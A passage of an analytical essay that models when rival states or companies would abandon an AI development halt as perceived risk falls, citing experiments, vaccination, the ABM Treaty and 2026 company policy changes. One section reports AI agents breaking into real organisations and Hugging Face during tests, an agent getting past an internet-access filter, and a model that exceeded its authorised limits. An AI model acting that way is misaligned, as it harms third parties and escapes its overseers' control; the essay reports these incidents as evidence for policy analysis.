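This seems to support the objection, since it means that an agreement can remain in force after it stops being useful. But a boundary as high as 33 per cent depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average only the racers' payoffs. The boundaries don't change in their version where a disaster hits careful rivals, but that version still leaves out people outside the race. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, the lower boundary at a speed gain of 1.5 would fall from 33 to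 about 4 per cent.

The boundary also depends on the value of speed. Because payoffs are per step, a team that finishes in two-thirds of the time gets a prize worth 50% more. If an early prize were worth no more than a late one, the racers would never be better off all being reckless, however small the risk.

When supremacy is a distant prospect, the conflict can reverse, so that racers take precautions even though they would earn more without them. Income from ordinary products then matters most, and precautions reduce it. With the paper's example values and no inspections, the racers would earn more by skipping precautions at any risk below 50 per cent. Yet teams that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move outcompete reckless ones once the risk is above 25 per cent. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in such cases, which again makes sense only if outsiders are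 safe.

### What regulators and experts would tolerate

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set limits far below these figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. American and European aviation authorities require that each type of failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than once per billion flight hours.

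With plausible values, the models by Aarne and Petrie and by Roussel and colleagues give defection cutoffs of roughly 10 to 25 per cent. A reactor that just met the nuclear goal would have a 0.4 per cent chance of core damage over 40 years. The cutoffs are about 25 to 60 times as high, for a far worse accident. The comparison is slightly unfair because superintelligence could bring far greater benefits than a new reactor. But even a limit a hundred times looser than the nuclear one would be 1 per cent a year.

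Nobody has agreed on an equivalent number for AI. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that there should be one limit above which risk is unacceptable (mean rating 1.25) and another below which it needs no further reduction (0.91). They also agreed that companies should keep reducing risk between these limits unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90).

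They were much less sure where the limits should come from. Expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) each got only lukewarm support, and many doubted that other industries' limits suit AI (0.82). They were evenly divided on whether exceeding a limit should automatically block a system's release (0.00), mainly because estimates of the risk are unreliable.

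The experts firmly rejected letting AI companies set the limits alone (−1.43) and opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include the people affected (1.08). This preference is sensible given the gap between private and social cutoffs, since companies and governments are the parties most likely to gain from a breakout. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, so the survey is better evidence of how experts would design a limit than of whether they want one.

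### How much risk economic growth could justify

A cost-benefit analysis can produce a number, but the answer varies enormously with how much people value additional wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The planner should go ahead if the risk is below

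1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

This has the same form as the defection cutoff, except that it counts everyone's welfare instead of one party's winnings.

The result depends on a parameter, γ, that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2 or more, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption grows. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a person's annual consumption, which is typical for the United States.

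| γ | Growth of 10 per cent | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

At γ = 2, rapid growth forever makes life only about 5 per cent better by this measure, so it isn't worth more than a 5 per cent risk of losing everything. Even infinite wealth adds little to that. Longer lives add more, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

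If AI brings only wealth and γ is 2 or 3, a party with a cutoff of 10 to 25 per cent would defect at two to thirteen times the risk the planner would accept. If AI also doubles everyone's lifespan, the planner would accept more risk than the party, and the objection that the agreement has lasted too long is correct. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI would provide life-extending medicine and whether a defector would share it.

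Jones's planner may still accept too much risk. In the model, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones notes that this could justify lower cutoffs. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the cutoff. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the cutoff from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because many future generations would also live longer.

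The planner also has to choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If safety research is still making progress, waiting may be better even when the risk is below the cutoff.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

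In the simplest version of Bostrom's argument, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then raise average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If success would add only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33 per cent. Bostrom also considers waiting for a safer launch. In most of his examples, the best delay is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

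A simple rule shows where such answers come from. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers a world that faces some yearly danger, h, which superintelligence would remove. Safety research reduces the risk of deployment at a rate of k a year. It is best to wait until that risk has fallen to

h/(h + k)

and then deploy. With Binder's example values, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1 per cent.

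The next table keeps the same rate of safety progress and changes only the danger of waiting. The figures for the government and the leader are invented.

| Who bears the danger of waiting | Danger per year | Deploy when the risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity, from other causes of extinction | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| People now alive, at the current death rate | 0.75 per cent | 7 per cent |
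| A government that fears destruction in a war | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| A leader with about ten years to live | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

Binder concludes that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so waiting is more dangerous for them than for humanity and they will accept a greater risk to stop waiting. If a new safety method cut the risk from 15 to 8 per cent, the government in the table would deploy, although humanity's long-term survival would require waiting until the risk fell to 1 per cent. Publishing the method could therefore make extinction more likely.

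The table has two rows for people now alive because Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent seems too high for estimating deaths during a short delay. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 people die each day, or only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, since most people with decades left won't die soon. Using the lower rate reduces the acceptable risk from 20 to 7 per cent.

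Even a 7 per cent risk is far higher than concern for humanity's survival alone would justify. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and according to a preface to the online version, an overall judgment would need to include other factors. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for moving fast abhorrent in present circumstances. But someone who would set the limit at 1 per cent for the sake of future generations should acknowledge that this asks people now alive to give up a real chance of much longer lives.

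Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. Jones likewise finds that people with little to consume should accept more risk for the sake of growth. So "everyone else" has no single cutoff either, and a limit chosen by healthy people in rich countries could be too strict for many of the people it was meant to protect.

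Bostrom often favours moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. Rivals may find this the hardest kind of pause to keep. Tan expects each side to rush once the other is close to finishing, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

None of this gives one party a good reason to break out alone. Bostrom assumes that the whole world gets the medicine, but a defector might keep much of the benefit, and a secret or hurried project would probably be more dangerous than an agreed one. If a breakout today carried a 15 per cent risk and a later joint launch carried 5 per cent, people now alive would do better to wait for the joint launch, for up to four years at Bostrom's death rate or almost 15 at the current one.

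## Evidence from experiments and past commitments that cooperation weakens as risk falls

The models predict that parties will cooperate while the risk is high and defect once it has fallen far enough. Nobody can yet test this on an AI treaty, because no treaty limits the development of advanced AI. The nearest evidence comes from games that researchers pay people to play, and from cases in which people, governments and companies gave up a protective commitment.

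### Paying to avert a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. Otherwise, the players lost all of that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

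A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20. The table shows what players could expect to keep if nobody paid anything, and how many groups reached the target.

| Risk if the group misses the target | Expected savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded less often as the risk fell. The break-even risk in this game is 50 per cent, where a player is left with €20 on average whether they pay a fair share or nothing. At 10 per cent (the bottom row), the precaution cost more than it was worth, so groups were right not to complete it, and their result isn't a failure to cooperate.

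The result at 90 per cent risk is more worrying. Reaching the target was worth five times as much as paying nothing, yet half the groups missed it. Many fell just short, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes as the worst possible result, since the players had paid and could still lose what they had left. A risk so far above the cutoff gave them good reason to cooperate, but they also had to trust each other to keep paying until they reached the target.

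According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so some players may also have given to support the cause.

Each group in this experiment faced a fixed risk. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that research on this dilemma has nearly always held the risk constant, although countries' perception of it would change along with their policies. An AI agreement would probably start when the risk looked high and then have to survive as the risk fell.

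*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) came closer to that situation by changing the risk halfway through. In the experiment, 286 people in Spain played a similar game once a day for 28 days. Each day they joined new groups of six, received 100 points each, and had to collect 300 points as a group. Some faced a 90 per cent risk for the first 14 days and a 60 per cent risk afterwards, and the rest faced the risks in the opposite order.

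Overall, 75 per cent of groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when it was 60 per cent. Cooperation weakened even though it was still worthwhile at 60 per cent risk, where equal contributions towards the target left each player with 50 points, against an average of 40 if nobody contributed.

Cooperation weakened slowly, though. On the last day at 90 per cent risk, players contributed 51.9 points on average. The next day, at 60 per cent, they contributed 49.3, and the average then fell by about a third of a point a day. Players who had started at 60 per cent were contributing only 46.7 by their fourteenth day. When the risk rose for these players, their average contribution rose at once to 52.3 and stayed there.

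Szekely and colleagues attribute the slow decline to social norms. Each day, players reported what they expected others to contribute and what they thought others considered right. These expectations were stronger and more consistent at the higher risk. Players offered an average of 34 points if most of the group would contribute little and approved of contributing little, and 52 if most would contribute at least half and thought everyone should.

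Officials who had spent years complying with an AI agreement might have similar habits, which would give the agreement some protection as the danger receded. But that protection could be weak. A group needed an average of 50 points per player, so a small fall, from 51.9 to 49.3, put the average below the requirement. An agreement that collapses when one party leaves is also sensitive to small changes.

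Szekely and colleagues did not test risks below 50 per cent, where a strong norm might keep people paying for a precaution they would be better off without. They also moved players to new groups every day, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate against a particular person, as states can.

*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* compared experimental results from before and after the arrival of Covid-19, using the same two levels of risk. The average payment rose only from 49.6 to 50.4 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. People seem to have responded mainly to the risk attached to the decision itself, and little to a general sense of danger.

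### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which some players, unlike those in the games above, didn't know exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. The players were 400 students in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Players could announce their intentions beforehand but were not bound by them.

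Half the groups knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid the loss. For the other half, a spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. Groups that knew the threshold bought about 150 chips and avoided the loss in 18 of 20 cases. Groups that didn't know it bought fewer than 80 and failed in all 20 attempts. In half of the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was also uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

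Cooperation collapses because uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the size of the loss and the average threshold stay the same. If the group needs 150 chips and the other nine members have bought 15 each, a player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €1 on an expensive chip but loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

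Players were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold. Of those who knew it, 98 per cent paid at least as much as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know it paid less. Two of the groups with a known threshold failed, each because one of its ten players paid far less than promised.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the threshold lies within a range of about 16 chips or fewer. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, gives the results.

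| Possible thresholds | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40 per cent |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80 per cent |

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the danger point (the safety level) lies. Real governments might know only that AI will become uncontrollable within the next several generations of models. One more step by one party would then slightly increase the danger to everyone but might greatly increase that party's power. If the laboratory result carries over, research that located the danger point more precisely could strengthen an agreement.

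Evidence about the danger point might also be useful even if it arrives late. Hurlstone and colleagues put players in groups of six, gave them $40 each, and let them pay into a common account over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, but after five rounds some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

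Groups that knew the threshold paid $119 on average, while groups that did not know it and received no warning paid $101. A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 had no reliable effect. A warning that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the average to $124, but this was still not enough to reliably avoid catastrophe. So cooperation can recover halfway through if the new information is precise. AI researchers are far from locating any danger point to within 10 per cent.

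The players in all these experiments could lose only a modest sum, faced no harm beyond that, and could not gain power over one another. Holding back money in the climate games made a player slightly richer, whereas a state might break an AI agreement to dominate the others.

### A laboratory AI race

In a newer experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

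A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs imply that, when both players stick to one choice throughout, safe development is the better response to a safe rival only if the maximum risk is at least 52 per cent. At 10 per cent, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice.

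Actual behaviour changed far less than that. Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. (One chart's caption states this difference backwards.) Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, contrary to the study's registered prediction.

Even the difference of eight percentage points is doubtful. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About 70 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 per cent version. When they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

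The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. People would act this way in a stag hunt, and the result supports the concern that suspicion alone can bring down an agreement. However, the analysis was exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as proof that one move causes the next.

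The paper's evidence about falling behind is weaker than its title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, the player in front was less likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. After a round in which only the player in front had chosen unsafe development, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe development.

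A more basic limit of the experiment is that recklessness endangered only the reckless winner. An AI catastrophe would harm a careful rival too, and that shared danger might hold an agreement together. The experiment can't show whether people would have been more cautious if the loser had also stood to lose everything. Tan argues that this would make no difference in races already under way.

### Leaving a protective arrangement when disease is rare

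Vaccination offers evidence from real decisions with serious consequences. A parent who vaccinates a child accepts a small burden or risk to avoid a larger one, and also protects other people. As more families vaccinate, the disease becomes rarer and each parent has less reason to vaccinate.

*Private Vaccination and Public Health* (Philipson 1996) found, in American data, that parents had their young children first vaccinated against measles sooner where the disease was more common. A programme that made measles rarer therefore also reduced part of the demand for vaccination.

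Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out where this would lead if parents considered only their own child. Let r be the perceived risk from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk from catching the disease. Let R be the number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. When a share P of the population vaccinates, an unvaccinated child's chance of eventually catching the disease is

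1 − 1/(R(1 − P)).

Parents vaccinate as long as this chance is greater than r, so the share who do so settles at

P = 1 − 1/(R(1 − r)).

Eliminating a disease requires vaccinating a share 1 − 1/R of the population, where R is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Voluntary vaccination always falls short of this share if parents think the vaccine carries any risk. For a disease like measles, with R at about 15, elimination requires 93.3 per cent coverage. Parents who think the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as the disease stop vaccinating when coverage reaches 92.6 per cent, and those who think it is half as dangerous stop at 86.7 per cent. The remaining families defect because other families' vaccinations have reduced the risk of infection enough to make defecting safe.

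People also stop vaccinating when they come to see the vaccine as more dangerous. In Britain in the 1970s, whooping cough vaccination fell from about 80 to about 30 per cent of children after reports linking the vaccine to brain damage frightened parents. The rarity of the disease probably contributed, since parents who had seldom seen whooping cough had less to weigh against the reports. Bauch and Earn also show that uptake is harder to restore after such a scare than it was to lose, even if fear of the vaccine largely disappears.

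Vaccination supports the claim that people relax a precaution as the danger becomes less visible, but it is a poor guide to what would happen after parties defect from an AI agreement. When too many parents stop vaccinating their children, the disease returns, and fear leads some of them to start again. This correction works because an outbreak harms some children but leaves society able to respond. If the first visible consequence of a broken AI agreement were the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, nobody would have the chance to rejoin.

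The incentives also differ. A parent who declines a vaccine avoids a small burden but gains no power over the neighbours. One family's refusal does not end a vaccination programme, whereas one major state's exit could end an AI agreement.

### The withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer parallel because the parties were rival states and the danger was nuclear war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first, so both would be safer if both stayed vulnerable.

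On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty was made for a different world, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and neither did the hostility that had kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch. He also said the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states". The first reason resembles that of a party whose estimate of the danger has fallen below its threshold for cooperating, while the second is a new benefit from leaving.

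The timing suggests that the first reason, reduced hostility, does not fully explain the withdrawal. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another ten years. In 1997 the Clinton administration signed an agreement to carry it over to Russia and other successor states. If reduced hostility had been enough, the United States could have left much earlier.

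Opinion shifted after 1998. That July, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that countries such as North Korea and Iran could develop missiles able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. In August, North Korea launched a rocket over Japan. The following year, Congress passed a law calling for a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Bush then campaigned on missile defence, won, and made Rumsfeld his defence secretary. The withdrawal therefore followed both a new threat and a change of government.

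But the new threat may not fully explain the withdrawal either. President Reagan wanted a missile shield in the 1980s, when hostility was high, but his administration stayed in the treaty while trying to reinterpret it more loosely. The United States also stayed in the early 1990s, when the hostility had gone but the wish for defences was weaker. It left once low hostility had made leaving less risky and new threats had made it more valuable. Three episodes can't prove a rule, and missile defence technology had also improved, but the pattern fits the models fairly well.

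Russia's first reaction seemed to confirm that leaving would have few consequences. President Putin called the American decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The following June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal. He had his own reasons for saying so, and Russia might have built some of them anyway. Even so, the full consequences of a withdrawal may not appear for years, and a government that judges the danger by its rival's immediate reaction could underestimate it.

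The case is limited evidence about AI because leaving the treaty created little immediate risk by itself. The United States gave six months' notice, its defences took years to build, and both countries still had enough weapons to deter each other. A state that broke out of an AI agreement could face most of its danger within months, and a mistake might leave nobody to negotiate a replacement.

### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

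Two AI companies changed their commitments or practices in 2026, possibly because the risk, the competition or the safeguards had changed. Neither company was breaking an agreement with its rivals.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger its models posed. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

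That condition points to rivals as the main cause, because it makes the duty to stop depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. A belief that AI had become safer would not require such a condition. The company's later statements did not describe the danger as receding either. In June, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking to do harm.

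The revised policy resembles the behaviour of the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model, which is much more willing than a state with no lead to pause while its rival races. A company could therefore withdraw a promise to pause because it had concluded that it was no longer far enough ahead, even if its view of the danger had not changed.

Anthropic still paused some activities later in the year after something had gone wrong, even though it had given up its general promise to stop. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

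OpenAI's pauses are better evidence about changes in perceived risk, because the company stopped and restarted within weeks. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's own account, says that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

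On 20 September, after the restart, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

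In this case, perceived risk does seem to have influenced OpenAI. It stopped after incidents raised its estimate of the risk, and it said it would restart only with new safeguards. That condition is much what the models predict for a party that resumes when its estimate falls back below its cutoff. Competition may also have hastened the August restart, since rivals were releasing AI models throughout the summer, and the timing alone can't separate the two influences. If OpenAI restarted because it was confident that the new controls were sufficient, the incident three weeks later showed that its confidence was premature.

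These pauses were short, and no rival gained a decisive advantage from them. A government deciding whether to end a halt of several years would have far more at stake and might be much less willing to stop again. OpenAI could also revise its estimate because the July and September incidents did limited damage. A state that underestimated the risk of an irreversible catastrophe might not get a similar warning first.

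## Estimating a party's cutoff and noticing that it has been crossed

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, outsiders could see that the company thought the remaining risk was acceptable. They couldn't see how large it thought the risk was, or how much more risk would have made it keep waiting. Partners in an AI safety agreement would know as little about each other. Inspectors can count a party's chips but can't measure its incentives, so its partners can only estimate its cutoff from what it seems to want, the risks it has taken before, and what it says or demands.

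### Working from a party's aims

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the cutoff is 1 − 1/(Uq), where U is the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement and q is the first defector's chance of winning. An analyst might estimate U from a government's speeches, strategy papers and budgets, and q from its chips, its researchers and the speed of inspections. Small errors in either estimate have large effects on the cutoff.

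| Value of winning (U) | Cutoff if q is 0.75 | Cutoff if q is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | 7 per cent |
| 1.35 | 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 1.5 | 11 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1.65 | 19 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 33 per cent | 44 per cent |

Suppose the analyst estimates U at 1.5 and q at 0.9, which gives a cutoff of 26 per cent. If the estimate of U could be off by 10 per cent in either direction, the true cutoff could be anywhere from 18 to 33 per cent. If q could also be off by 10 per cent, the range grows to between 9 and 39 per cent. The analyst cannot estimate U that precisely from a strategy paper, and Aarne and Petrie consider values of U from about 1 to 10.

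Governments also tailor these papers to their audience. A ministry that wants money for its AI programme may tell legislators that the country must win no matter what, while the foreign ministry tells treaty partners that it wants only stability. An analyst would overestimate the cutoff by believing the first claim and underestimate it by believing the second.

### Working from risks already taken

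A government that took a gamble with a 5 per cent risk and declined a similar one at 15 per cent presumably has a cutoff between those figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how some regulators have reasoned this way, looking at the risks that people accept when they drive or that society accepts from industries with comparable benefits.

Such inferences transfer badly from one activity to another. Koessler and her co-authors cite a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. Depending on the industry and the country, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. These are tolerable-risk limits, not cutoffs, but they show that a government that is strict about tunnels may be relaxed about something else.

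The formula shows why the same problem arises with states. If a state accepted a 5 per cent risk of disaster in a contest it was 90 per cent sure of winning, its U must have been at least 1/(0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.17. In an AI race with only a 75 per cent chance of winning, a state with U at 1.17 would have no cutoff, because it would not defect even at zero risk. Its rivals would be wrong to conclude from the earlier gamble that it would defect at 5 per cent.

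The observer also needs to know what the party believed at the time. A leader may have thought a risk was one in a hundred when historians put it at one in ten. AI companies leave little evidence of this kind. They accepted some risk with every release without naming a figure, and Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that the companies did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

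Past conduct is harder to fake than public statements, but a party that knows its rivals are watching can still try. For example, it gives up little by delaying a minor product for a few weeks, and the delay can make it look cautious before a much more important decision.

### Asking and bargaining

Partners could ask a government at what level of risk it would leave, but it might lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes researching lie detection and using it in interviews with high-risk researchers and with officials who might know about covert projects. The technology has a poor record. Aftergood (2021) describes a 2008 report in which JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, told the Defense Department that reliably detecting malicious intent from a person's body or behaviour was far from possible. Even a perfect lie detector would help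 less with a cutoff than with a hidden data centre, because an official can know that a data centre exists but may not know what the government would do at a level of risk it has never faced.

Bargaining gives a party a reason to exaggerate its readiness to leave. Suppose the risk from a race is 20 per cent, and the party has a 90 per cent chance of winning if it defects first. If its U is 1.5, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for staying, so a concession worth 0.08 would keep it in the agreement. If its U is 1.2, defecting is worth 0.86 and it would stay without a concession. But it can claim that its U is 1.5 and ask for one.

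Its partner can hardly refuse. If the partner also values winning at 1.5, it would expect only 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 from a race it started late, compared with 1 under the agreement. Giving up 0.08 to avoid a loss of 0.88 makes sense if the threat is more than 9 per cent likely to be genuine. The bluff therefore works even on a partner that is 90 per cent sure it is a bluff, at least until other parties notice and try it too.

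A party that plans to defect has the opposite motive. If it seems cautious, its partners may accept slower inspections, which would improve its chance of winning. Since parties may lie in either direction, nobody can correct their statements by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

A state's willingness to accept fast inspections is better evidence that it plans to stay in an agreement than a statement is. Accepting them would take away the head start a state hoping to defect is counting on, but would take little from a state that plans to stay. Refusal is weaker evidence of a plan to defect, because states that intend to comply also have secrets to protect.

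### How far anyone can trust the risk estimate

A party can cross its cutoff because its estimate of the risk has fallen, even if its goals haven't changed. Koessler and colleagues argue that such estimates are still too unreliable to decide important matters alone. They would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model gains an ability chosen in advance, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Testers can measure an ability much more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster.

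The probability is hard to estimate partly because there have been few incidents to learn from, so assessors depend on models and expert judgment. The incidents of 2026 have added some data since Koessler and her co-authors wrote, but only about failures that did limited damage. Researchers also don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious groups and weak points in society. Two rival states would have to combine four such bodies of knowledge, most of them secret.

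They also warn that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the method is uncertain enough to make those estimates look plausible. In an agreement between rivals, estimates could be biased up or down. A party that wants to leave the agreement benefits if everyone thinks the danger has passed, while a party that wants its rivals to keep waiting benefits if they think it hasn't.

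One of their remedies is to divide a risk into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate the chances of conceiving, acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the weapon, so none of them could aim for a convenient total. But a shared bias would still compound. If the probabilities multiply and each of the five assessors gives an estimate a fifth too low, the combined figure is about a third of what it should be.

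For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Governments should be equally cautious when an estimate falls, because a drop from 20 to 12 per cent may be noise.

A shared account of the evidence would narrow some disagreements. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews for governments what AI can do, what dangers it poses and how well safeguards work. Two governments that accepted all of its findings could still disagree widely about how likely an AI race is to end in catastrophe. Such a review also depends on what developers are willing to disclose.

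### When one party learns that the danger is lower

A state may cross its cutoff because its safety researchers make a discovery that nobody else knows about. In the halt between states A and B, a win was worth 10, a defeat −10 and a catastrophe −50, and each state's cutoff was about 17 per cent. Suppose both put the risk at 30 per cent until A's researchers find a way to reduce the risk from A's own system to 10 per cent. A has now crossed its cutoff without adding chips, building a data centre or changing its policy, and it expects to gain 4 by racing alone. B still thinks that A would lose 8 by doing so, and sees no reason to worry.

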